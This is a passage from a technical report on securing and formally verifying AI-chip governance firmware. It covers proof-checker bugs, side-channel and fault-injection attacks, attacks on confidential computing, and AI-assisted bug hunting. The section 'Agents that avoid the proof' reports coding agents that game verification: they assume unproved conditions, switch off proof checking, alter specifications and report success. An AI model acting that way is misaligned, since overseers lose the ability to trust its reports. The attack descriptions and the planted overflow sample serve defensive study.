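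Testing the chip against a second team's licensing software would probably miss this error. An honest authority never issues the same number twice, so every test would pass. Finding the error requires testing the chip the way a cheating owner would use it.

### Specification errors in real projects

The AI-written security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* contained two defects that its proofs did not cover. In FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers, the agent encoded two bits of the message in each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two inputs to the formula that derives the session keys. The opening handshake succeeded because it does not use those keys, but the first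 encrypted packet failed when the software was tested against OpenSSH, an independent program. In both cases the agent had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows, and nobody had stated the property that the code violated.

A mistake can survive even when a specification exists. Symbolic Software alleges that a rival's ML-KEM library had a constant that was wrong from the first version of the specification in August 2024. It says the build settings made the proof tool accept the affected module without checking it, while a status page listed the module as verified. The company is one side in a dispute, but anyone can check a published project for such settings.

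AI-written specifications can contain mistakes that are hard to see. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes how the cryptography company Succinct had Claude translate the main theorems of a 30-page paper into Lean and prove them. The proofs exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of secrecy than its method provides. But Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there exists" in the statements, which can greatly change their meaning. For example, "for every chip there exists a key that identifies it" describes chips with their own keys, while "there exists a key that identifies every chip" describes a single shared key, which an owner could extract from one chip and use to impersonate all of them. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real attackers would.

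People at Succinct spent most of their effort on these statements and definitions, revising them dozens of times. Dalal recommends writing the trusted base by hand and leaving only the proofs to the AI. This is good advice for P1 and P2, which fit on a page. It is less practical for a processor model, which may need thousands of lines, but engineers can test such a model by running the same instructions on it and on the real chip.

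Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They also argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. For firmware, a mismatch between the formal and written proofs is harmless as long as the formal proof proves the right theorem. The general result about ambiguity also does not prevent people from settling the meaning of one page about licences.

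### Agents that avoid the proof

An agent can also leave the specification alone and evade the work of proving it. SPARK has a command, `pragma Assume`, that makes the prover take a statement as true. When the agent in *The Prover Is the Judge* could not prove some conditions about ML-KEM, it assumed them and reported success. In the licence check, one line before step 4 would be enough:

```ada
pragma Assume (L.Seq > Stored_Seq);
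```

The prover would then conclude that every accepted licence has a new number, even if the code never compared the numbers.

Human review caught the agent's assumptions, and Philipp, who ran the study, added a rule against them to the agent's instructions. But the agent then excluded many parts of the code from proof by setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Some code, such as the code for network connections, legitimately needs that setting, so Philipp relied on written rules and human review rather than an automatic ban.

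*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) reports similar trouble with an agent used to write and verify a small logic solver in Rocq. The agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove. Once, it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving a revised version correct. Spiwack recommends separating the important statements from the proofs, because a reader can easily miss one changed line among thousands.

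In Succinct's project, by contrast, Claude never took a shortcut that would have compromised the verification, as far as Dalal could tell. When a mistake in a definition made a theorem weaker than the paper's, Claude still proved the stronger version internally, although the weaker one would have been easier. Claude had standing instructions never to change a definition or theorem statement without permission, which may have helped. All three accounts come from individual projects with different tools, so they do not show how often agents cheat, and a chipmaker has to plan for an agent that might.

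Lean makes this fairly easy. Its developers offer a tool called Comparator, which takes the agreed theorem from one file and the proof from another. According to its page in Lean's package registry, the user also lists the axioms the proof may rely on. If an agent changes the theorem in its own file, or adds "licences are never reused" as an axiom, the comparison fails. Comparator would still accept a proof of the faulty P2 above if people had put that theorem in the first file.

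### Bugs in the proof checker

A proof checker's kernel must never accept a proof of a contradiction, because a contradiction implies every other statement. Anyone who can prove that 0 = 1 can also prove P2 for a chip that accepts every licence it receives.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the mistake. For certain nested data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type and checks that. If a parameter appeared in none of the original type's fields, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the term supplied for it. An invalid term there could lead to a contradiction. Lean's ordinary input language rejects such a term, but an attacker can send it to the kernel directly. The developers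 submitted a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the overlooked parameter, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. A newer version had already fixed that bug.

AI made such bugs easier to find. According to release notes from Lean (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol helped find another kernel bug, which was fixed six days before Kumar's. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more. According to Lean's notes for the August release, some of the bugs it fixed could also have caused Comparator to give wrong results unless the user had run an external checker.

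Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, doubted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that extra checkers were much use. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that had passed a kernel, and he preferred to make kernels smaller so that there is less to get wrong. Two days later, de Moura reported that the checker nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam had found. That answers part of the objection, although researchers had gone looking for those bugs and nobody had relied on a false proof. Smaller kernels would still help, and Lean's developers are now simplifying theirs.

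The larger response came in October, when De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced a command that rechecks a project with Lean's own kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can accept a contradiction only if set theory itself contains one. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

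The proof about con-leche also has a trusted base. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could hide a mistake. Lean's compiler could also translate con-leche incorrectly. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions go through different compilers, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

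When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner has not yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but others expect this to change. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet by its two authors on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny.

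### Beneath the proofs

In April 2026, a programmer tested lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had it attack the library over a weekend. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the verified code across about 106 million test runs.

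They did find a bug in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes of memory. If a malicious file set n to 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the allocated memory could hold. Every version of Lean had this bug. Claude also crashed the library through the code that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified.

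A second runtime bug turned up in September. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a fault in how Lean cuts up text to make a very short proof appear with blue check marks. Ilunga, of the security company Trail of Bits, found the fault while reviewing code with GPT-5.6 and stresses that it was not a kernel bug.

For governance firmware, it is safest to keep Lean's runtime off the chip. If the proof is about the firmware's machine instructions, Lean runs only on the computers that check the proof, and using several checkers with different runtimes can guard against a fault in one of them. The proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* are instead about source code, so they also depend on the GNAT compiler, which has no correctness proof.

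Adding more checkers will not expose an error in the machine model, because they all use the same model. Coopersmith (2026), writing on a mailing list about open-source security, gave the example of Spectre and Meltdown. These flaws, published in 2018, arise because processors execute some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, leaving traces that can reveal secrets. Proofs offered no protection because their models did not include this behaviour. Such models usually also omit physical effects such as voltage spikes.

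### Four questions about an AI-written proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before believing such a claim:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
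4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A human reader has to answer the first question. The post's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

The statement can also take a lot of reading. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of the hardest ones. Sometimes the Lean code proves something different from the paper's main theorem. In October, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state that theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader might assume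 so.

Computers can do most of the checking for the other three questions. Compiling a proof may require a powerful machine. Buzzard could not compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also advises running unfamiliar code in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can execute programs hidden in it. For the third question, Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and for the fourth, the reader can check the proof with other kernels.

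Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a self-audit of 26 Lean files from a website written by AI models. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. A regulator would therefore have to record the exact Lean version along with the proof.

A proof about firmware also requires checking that the processor modeled in the theorem behaves like the one in the chip, and that the bytes in the theorem are the ones the chip runs. Proofs in mathematics don't need these checks because they don't model a machine. Attestation can provide the second check, since the chip reports a hash of its firmware.

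### How rival states could check the same proof

Governments that check a proof for themselves do not have to share a checker. For two rivals, the procedure might go like this:

1. They agree on a file that contains the machine model, the four properties and the permitted axioms, and each keeps a copy.
2. The manufacturer sends both governments the firmware and its proof in Lean's export format. As *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out, such a file is inert. A checker reads it as data and never has to run code from the other side.
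3. Each government runs a checker that its own engineers have written or inspected, on its own computers.
4. The checker confirms that the theorem matches the agreed file, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that every step is valid.
5. Inspectors compare the hash of the proved firmware with the hashes that the chips attest.

A state could write its own checker, since the public collection of Lean checkers already has 36 entries. Lean FRO encourages anyone to build one, because disagreements between checkers expose bugs. The state might also keep one of its checkers secret, so that a cheat could not tailor a proof to it. Kumar's proof could exploit faults in two checkers because the code of both was public.

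The file in step 1 is the hard part. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer while people check the question, and doubts that people can delegate deciding what they want. AI can make that easier, since each government could have its own AI restate the file in plain language and search for behaviour that the file permits but the government would dislike. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* recommends treating every new definition as suspiciously as mathematicians treat a new axiom, and an AI working for a rival would have good reason to do so.

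But some disagreements are about policy. P3 requires work to stop when the counter reaches the allowance, and a government has to decide whether a hospital's computation may finish first. "Unit of work" could mean a clock cycle or an arithmetic operation, and the choice favours whoever has the more efficient chips. One side may want a theorem that the chip always works while it has a valid licence, while the other may want the power to revoke licences early. A checker can show that these demands contradict each other, but the governments have to negotiate which one to give up.

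## Side channels and fault injection

A proof about a chip's logic or firmware concerns the values of its bits. But the chip also draws current, emits electromagnetic radiation and takes time to finish each task, and all three can depend on a secret. A drop in the supply voltage can also change bits in ways that no instruction specifies. The proofs described so far leave out these effects, so a licence check proved to satisfy P1 to P4 could still fail when an owner physically attacks the chip.

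A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as timing or power use, that reveals secret data. It threatens the chip's private attestation key but not the licences, because the chip checks those with a public key. Fault injection means disturbing a chip so that it skips or miscalculates a step. Its natural target is the comparison that accepts or rejects a licence.

### How a key leaks

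Many chips sign messages with elliptic-curve cryptography, which processes a secret number one bit at a time. A simple implementation performs one operation for every bit and an extra one when the bit is 1. The extra operations take time and show up in a recording of the chip's power use, so anyone who has one can read off the secret.

The basic defence is constant-time code, which runs the same instructions in the same order whatever the secret is. For example, the chip might always do the extra operation and discard the result when the bit is 0. This removes the obvious pattern, but a register that changes from 0 to 1 still draws slightly more current than one that stays at 0. An attacker can find such small differences by averaging many recordings.

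### The standard leakage test

Engineers test for these differences statistically. They record the chip's power use many times while it processes one fixed input, and many times while it processes random inputs. Each recording is a trace. If power use doesn't depend on the data, the two groups should have the same average at every moment, apart from noise. A statistic called Welch's t compares the difference in averages with the noise:

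t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average at one moment, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of traces. Laboratories usually fail a chip if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

Suppose the averages are 10.00 and 10.02 units and both standard deviations are 0.5. With 10,000 traces in each group, the denominator is about 0.0071 and the magnitude of t is about 2.8, so the chip passes. With 40,000 traces in each group, the denominator falls to about 0.0035 and the magnitude of t rises to about 5.7, so the same chip fails. It crosses the threshold at roughly 25,300 traces per group.

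A pass means only that the laboratory found no leak large enough to detect with the number of traces it collected, so a certificate is of little use unless it gives that number. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a detectable difference may not be enough to recover a key. In addition, t exceeds 4.5 by chance about once in 150,000 comparisons, so a trace with a million sample points should produce about seven false alarms. Laboratories therefore repeat the test and count only the points that fail both times.

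The number of traces an attack needs also matters for the design of a governance mechanism, because the owner can record a trace each time the chip answers an attestation request. At 100 answers a second, an owner could collect 40,000 traces in under seven minutes. If the hardware allowed only one answer a minute, collecting them would take about four weeks. Giving every chip its own key also helps, since an owner with 10,000 chips then cannot pool their traces to find one key.

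### Masking

Masking splits each secret bit into random pieces called shares. To mask a bit a, the chip draws a random bit a₁ and computes a₀ = a ⊕ a₁, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of a, so the power a circuit uses to handle one share reveals nothing about a. An attacker has to combine measurements of both shares to learn a.

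The difficulty is computing with a secret without ever putting it back together. XOR is easy because the chip can work on each share separately. An AND gate is harder because every share of one input has to meet every share of the other. One safe method, domain-oriented masking, adds a fresh random bit r:

- c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)
- c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

XORing c₀ and c₁ cancels r and leaves ab, the correct answer. Without r, c₀ would equal a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀b. This is always 0 when b is 0 but is 1 half the time when b is 1, so its average would reveal b.

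Engineers can check this mathematically before they build the circuit. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) explains how the tool REBECCA does it. REBECCA writes 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, which turns XOR into multiplication and every gate into a sum of products. In this notation, the unsafe gate a₀b becomes ½ + ½a₀ + ½b − ½a₀b. The term ½b contains a secret and no random mask, so the gate's output is correlated with the secret. Including r multiplies every term by r, so no secret appears without a mask. REBECCA overestimates the set of terms that might be present, so it may reject a safe gate but will not pass one that leaks under its model.

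Real circuits break the assumptions behind the simplest version of this check. Signals travel along wires of different lengths, so r may reach its XOR gate slightly late. For a fraction of a nanosecond, the circuit computes a₀b and leaks b. REBECCA has a second leakage model for such brief states, and designers prevent them by holding the masked value in a register until it has settled. Registers can also cause leaks. If the chip overwrites a₀ with a₁ in the same register, the stored bit flips exactly when a is 1, and the flip draws current. A checker catches this only if its model includes transitions. Neighbouring wires can also influence each other electrically, and the RTL doesn't show which wires will be neighbours, so a masked chip still needs leakage tests after manufacture.

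How much masking helps depends on noise. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), as noise rises, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. If each extra share multiplied the traces needed by 100, recovering a secret split into three shares would take 10,000 times as many traces as recovering an unmasked one. On a chip with little noise, the multiplier might be close to one.

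Raspberry Pi has tested a masked design publicly. Its RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor for embedded devices), decrypts its firmware with the AES cipher at start-up, using code that splits secrets into several shares and performs operations in random order. In July 2025 the company offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on this code. Nobody had won after almost six months, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), so the company switched off the random ordering and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. Its own engineers could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not narrow down an ordinary key. This is encouraging evidence for masking, although $20,000 would not buy much of a specialist laboratory's time, and a smuggled AI cluster is worth thousands of times more than the prize.

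### Neural networks that read keys from traces

Neural networks have made masked designs easier to attack and to test. In a profiled attack, the attacker first records traces from a device whose key is known and trains a network to predict the key from them. The network then predicts the unknown key of a similar device. Researchers used to pick out the relevant 1% or so of each trace by hand and attack one byte of the key at a time.

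Gammell and Roy (2026), in *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, on whole traces from AES code that splits each secret into two shares. On the variable-key version of ASCAD, a public set of such traces, the network identified a commonly tested byte of the key from a single trace 99.97% of the time, compared with 95.94% for an earlier specialised transformer. If it did as well on all 16 bytes, it would recover the whole key from one trace at least 99.5% of the time. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card.

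The result has limits. ASCAD's traces come from a small 8-bit microcontroller, which has far less noise than an AI chip. Gammell and Roy tested only AES with two shares, and caution that their comparisons with earlier work do not control for computing power or tuning. Attestation keys normally belong to a signature scheme rather than AES, but *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* also describes networks that attack elliptic-curve cryptography when the traces are misaligned, so random delays offer less protection than they used to.

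Profiling also requires a device with a known key, which the owner of a governed chip doesn't start with. But an owner with thousands of chips could extract the key from one by destructive laboratory work and train a network on that chip's traces. The network might then recover the keys of the other chips without opening them. Other methods need no device with a known key. In one, which the same survey attributes to Timon, the attacker trains a network for each possible value of a piece of the key. The correct value stands out because it gives the network a real pattern to learn. This works on masked designs even if the attacker doesn't know how the masking works.

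Defenders can use these methods to learn whether a leak is large enough to reveal the key, which they can't learn from a t-test. A chipmaker can train networks on traces from its own chips, using keys it chooses, which gives it better data than any attacker has. Because the networks take whole traces as input, engineers don't have to guess where the leak is. Gammell and Roy have released their code and trained networks, so a firm without side-channel specialists could start from those.

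### Predicting and repairing leaks before manufacture

A chipmaker can measure a chip's power use only after tape-out. Engineers can simulate it beforehand, but this takes many slow runs. Knechtel and colleagues describe NetlistWhisperer, a group of fine-tuned GPT models that read a design's list of gates and predict which ones would fail the leakage test. The models vote on each prediction because leaky gates are rare and a single model tends to miss them. NetlistWhisperer then rewrites the vulnerable parts with domain-oriented masking. Knechtel and colleagues call its predictions accurate but give no error rate.

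A missed leak does far more harm than a false alarm, so such predictions are better for directing engineers' attention than for certifying a design. The rewriting is easier to trust because a tool like REBECCA can check the masked circuit regardless of who wrote it. AI provers and proof checkers divide work in a similar way, but a checked circuit can still leak through physical effects that the tool's model leaves out.

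Knechtel and colleagues also describe LLM4PQC, in which AI agents turn reference code for post-quantum cryptography into hardware designs and make the running time independent of the secrets. An extension is meant to resist side channels more generally. A chip that stays in service for years may need post-quantum keys for attestation, and engineers have less experience protecting those. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) foresees a continuous loop in which AI finds weaknesses and refines the design. However, its main example of AI repair concerns RTL bugs, and fixing a logic bug does not necessarily remove a side-channel leak.

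AI agents can also run the measurements. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA as the first use of a language-model agent in physical side-channel analysis. The agent reads a description of the hardware, writes measurement scripts and improves them with statistical feedback from each test. A t-value would suit this feedback loop because it shows immediately whether a change in the measurement has made a leak clearer.

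The best quantitative results for agents come from software side channels. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAgent, which looks for ways that an iPhone app without special permissions could infer what the user is doing. A language model proposes possible leaks from the system's documentation. A verifier checks that each one matches the documentation, that an ordinary app could measure it, and that the measurements differ between activities. SCAgent found 39 previously unreported measurements that leak information, across 24 system interfaces. Using these and known leaks, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy. Without the previously known leaks, accuracy was 95.0%.

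This is a useful warning against closing known leaks one at a time. Xu and colleagues say that physical side channels would need new measurement methods, noise models and feasibility checks. But an AI chip also has an attack surface that software can reach, because it reports its temperature, clock speed and power use to the computer that controls it. Researchers have already attacked post-quantum key agreement by exploiting how processors adjust their clock speed. An agent like SCAgent could search a chip's reporting functions for similar leaks today.

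Another gap concerns chips that combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package, as leading AI chips now do. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) found no dedicated use of language models for securing such systems. They argue that current tools don't account for how chiplets are connected or which chiplets should trust which when they come from different suppliers.

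### Time protection

Secrets can also leak between programs on the same processor. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose the attestation code and the fan-control code share one. When the attestation code reads memory, it pushes some of the fan code's data out of the cache. The fan code's next read of that data is slower, and the delay reveals which part of memory the attestation code used. If the memory locations it reads depend on the key, a bug in the fan code could expose the key, even though the fan code has no permission to read it.

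The seL4 kernel's existing confidentiality proofs do not cover timing. Its researchers are working on a defence called time protection, which Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. With time protection, the kernel partitions the larger caches so that each program has its own section. Whenever it switches programs, it flushes the smaller caches by overwriting them with fixed content. A flush can take longer when there is more to clear, so the kernel also pads each switch by waiting until a fixed time has passed.

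Researchers have tested time protection on Arm and x86 processors and moved it to RISC-V with added hardware support, but the proof is less advanced. They published a formal definition in 2023, and in July 2026 they were still proving that the kernel's abstract description satisfies it. They also have to extend the proof to the C code. AI provers have recently become good at this sort of long proof about a well-documented kernel.

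Communication between programs makes the problem harder. Sison considers a data diode, where one program may send data to another through shared memory but must learn nothing in return. When the receiver reads the shared memory, it changes the cache, and the sender can detect that. Copying the data avoids the leak but is slow, reserving part of the cache wastes space, and a software method of clearing the cache still leaks. The researchers are now using a cache with hardware support for clearing one partition at a time.

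FlexHEG needs something like a data diode. The guarantee processor has to receive data about the owner's work, but no other program should be able to learn about that work from the processor's timing. A root of trust that runs only a few fixed programs can avoid most of these problems by having its own processor and memory. A guarantee processor that regularly loads new rules cannot rely on this isolation alone, so its designers would have to include the right cache hardware before tape-out.

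### Faults in the licence check

In step 3 of the licence check, the firmware jumps to the rejection code if the licence's sequence number is not new. If a voltage spike makes the processor skip that jump, the chip accepts an old licence and allows another six days of work. The firmware and its proof are still correct, but the proof assumes that the processor carries out every instruction.

The usual defence is to repeat the comparison and make acceptance hard to produce by accident:

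```c
#define YES 0x3CA5965Au
#define NO  0xC35A69A5u              // differs from YES in every bit

volatile uint32_t ok1 = NO, ok2 = NO;
ok1 = fresh(l.seq, read_seq());      // YES only if l.seq is larger
random_delay();
ok2 = fresh(l.seq, read_seq());
if (ok1 != YES) return REJECT;
if (ok2 != YES) return REJECT;
```

Skipping either jump is no longer enough, because the other one still rejects the licence. Flipping one bit of `ok1` doesn't help either, since turning NO into YES takes 32 bit flips. Both variables are declared `volatile` because the compiler might otherwise delete the second comparison as a repeat of the first. Engineers still have to inspect the machine code to confirm that both checks are there.

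An ordinary proof can't show the benefit of the second comparison, because it never changes the result on a processor that works properly. The theorem has to cover faults, for example by stating that the firmware never accepts an old licence, whichever single instruction the processor skips. For a function that executes 300 instructions, a simulator can test this in 300 runs, skipping a different instruction each time. Testing every pair takes 44,850 runs, which is still a small job for a computer. A coding agent could write such a simulator and rearrange the firmware until no skip makes it accept an old licence. These tests cover only skipped instructions, and real faults can also change data or turn one instruction into another.

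Repeating a check slows an attack but doesn't make it impossible. If one attempt in 1,000 skips a check and an attacker can make ten attempts a second, getting past one check takes about 100 seconds on average, and getting past two independent checks takes about 28 hours. The chip should also limit attempts, for example by waiting longer after each fault it detects. Disabling the chip permanently after a few faults would be more secure, but an unreliable power supply could then make an honest owner's hardware unusable.

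The circuit that enforces P3 resists faults better because it compares the work counter with the allowance at every clock tick. A fault that upsets one comparison gains the owner one tick of work, but a fault that changes a stored value has a lasting effect. Flipping bit 60 of the allowance register from 0 to 1 would add 2^60 cycles, or about 18 years of work at two billion cycles a second. The designer can store a second copy of the register with every bit inverted, and stop the chip if the two are ever not exact inverses.

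### Lessons from a public hacking challenge

The RP2350 was one of the first widely available microcontrollers with active defences against faults, according to *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*. Its glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a voltage disturbance, and its redundancy coprocessor helps the firmware repeat its checks and adds random delays. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. After nobody succeeded in the first month, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries. Hextree, a security team the company had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack.

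One winner read the memory with an ion beam. The other attacks used faults:

| Fault | Defence it had to overcome | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut to the one-time memory | A read of a known value next to each important read | The memory went on returning the known value, which the chip took for settings that allow debugging |
| Voltage spike during a reboot command | Fault-resistant code that receives the command | A later function trusted its inputs and had no protection |
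| Laser pulse just before the signature check | Glitch detectors | The laser didn't disturb the supply voltage, and the chip checked the signature on different data |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Glitch detectors and random delays | The pulses were too local to detect, and power measurements revealed the delays |

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults and the cost of laser attacks. The difficulty of injecting several faults matters for the licence check, because the 28-hour estimate assumes that the two faults are independent. An attacker who has learned to produce one reliably may find the next much easier. The reboot attack is the one a simulator might have caught, because it worked by skipping either of two particular instructions. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), who include several of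 the successful attackers, proposed further defences in a paper also called *Security through Transparency*.

Raspberry Pi then released a corrected version of the chip, the A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says the A4 fixes the vast majority of the reported problems, and Elektor's *RP2350 A4 stepping* lists fixes for all four faults in the table.

The A4 lasted about a year before researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, broke it with a laser, even with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity and debugging permanently disabled. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how they located the target by the faint light that working transistors give off. The attack required about $250,000 of equipment and destructive preparation of the chip.

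The chip stores its most important settings eight times and treats a setting as on if at least three copies are on. But another register can override the setting that disables debugging, and the laser had to change only two bits in that register. The licence check could have the same weakness. Storing the allowance twice and comparing the copies at every tick achieves little if the result travels to the arithmetic units on a single wire, because the attacker will aim at the wire. The redundancy has to extend to the circuit that does the arithmetic, as it does in Petrie's embedded off-switches.

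### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

Some governance proposals would avoid new hardware by running their checks on the server's main processor. Petrie and Aarne call this the most straightforward option for outside developers, and mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building records of AI training this way. The approach depends on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory, isolates it from the rest of the server and attests to what it is running. Researchers have recently broken both Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's version, SEV-SNP.

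In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed an interposer device between a server's processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. By recognising repeated results, they recovered one of Intel's attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from constant-time code on an AMD server, because such code is designed to prevent leaks through timing but not through memory that an attacker can observe.

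The stolen Intel key also undermined Nvidia's attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran the GPU work without protection. They didn't need to extract a key from the GPU, because the forged evidence from the main processor concealed the substitution. A GPU's attestation should therefore identify the machine the GPU is in without relying on evidence from the main processor.

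*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further in September with an interposer whose parts cost $159. The interposer takes minutes to install and drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypts correctly. The encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that each value is the latest one written. On Intel TDX, the attack lets an altered program pass attestation as an approved one.

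Losing freshness would break both P2 and P4 for the licence check. If the work counter and the sequence number were in external memory, an owner could let the chip work for six days and then restore the old values. Encrypting or signing them wouldn't help, because the old values would still decrypt or verify correctly. They belong in on-chip memory, or in external memory that the chip checks against a version number stored on-chip.

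Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from what they promise to prevent, and Intel (2025) said that *TEE.fail* did not change its position. The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but in chip governance the data centre's owner may be the attacker. Chuang and colleagues report that some users have responded by verifying that the processors are in a trusted location. A regulator cannot secure a location check this way, because the remedy depends on already knowing where the processors are.

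Other attacks don't require physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP in which the owner's software redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the owner controls. The security processor's start-up checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up, and the owner can forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* exploits how AMD processors predict where data is in the cache. It lets the owner's software read the state of protected programs, partly because of gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier attack. A sealed casing around the server would make it much harder to install an interposer but would not protect against either of these attacks.

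## Finding and fixing bugs in firmware

Attackers can reuse a firmware bug on other chips of the same model at almost no cost, unlike a laser attack. Proofs could rule out such bugs in the licence code, but an AI chip runs a lot of other firmware that nobody is likely to prove correct soon. Manufacturers have to search that other firmware for bugs and fix what they find.

### How an AI agent searches

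Suppose the licensing authority follows Petrie's advice and requires signatures from several regulators. Licences now vary in length, so each file states how many bytes of signatures it contains. The firmware copies the signatures into a 512-byte buffer before checking them:

```c
uint8_t  sigs[512];
uint16_t n;

if (len < 22) return REJECT;
n = file[20] | file[21] << 8;    // length stated in the file
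memcpy(sigs, file + 22, n);      // planted bug: nothing limits n
```

If the file states a length of 600, the firmware writes 88 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored there. This happens before the signature check, so an attacker doesn't need a valid licence.

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, divide an agent's search into five phases. For the licence parser they would go like this:

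1. The agent maps how outside data enters the firmware, and notes that licence files come from the owner.
2. It chooses what to look for. C code that reads files often mishandles lengths, so it starts there.
3. It traces `n` back to the file, sees no limit on it, and predicts that a length above 512 will corrupt memory.
4. It writes a test with such a file and runs the parser under a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. If nothing happens, the agent looks for a check it overlooked, then revises the prediction or drops it.
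5. It reports the confirmed bug and proposes a patch.

The patch is one line before the copy:

```c
if (n > len - 22 || n > sizeof sigs) return REJECT;
```

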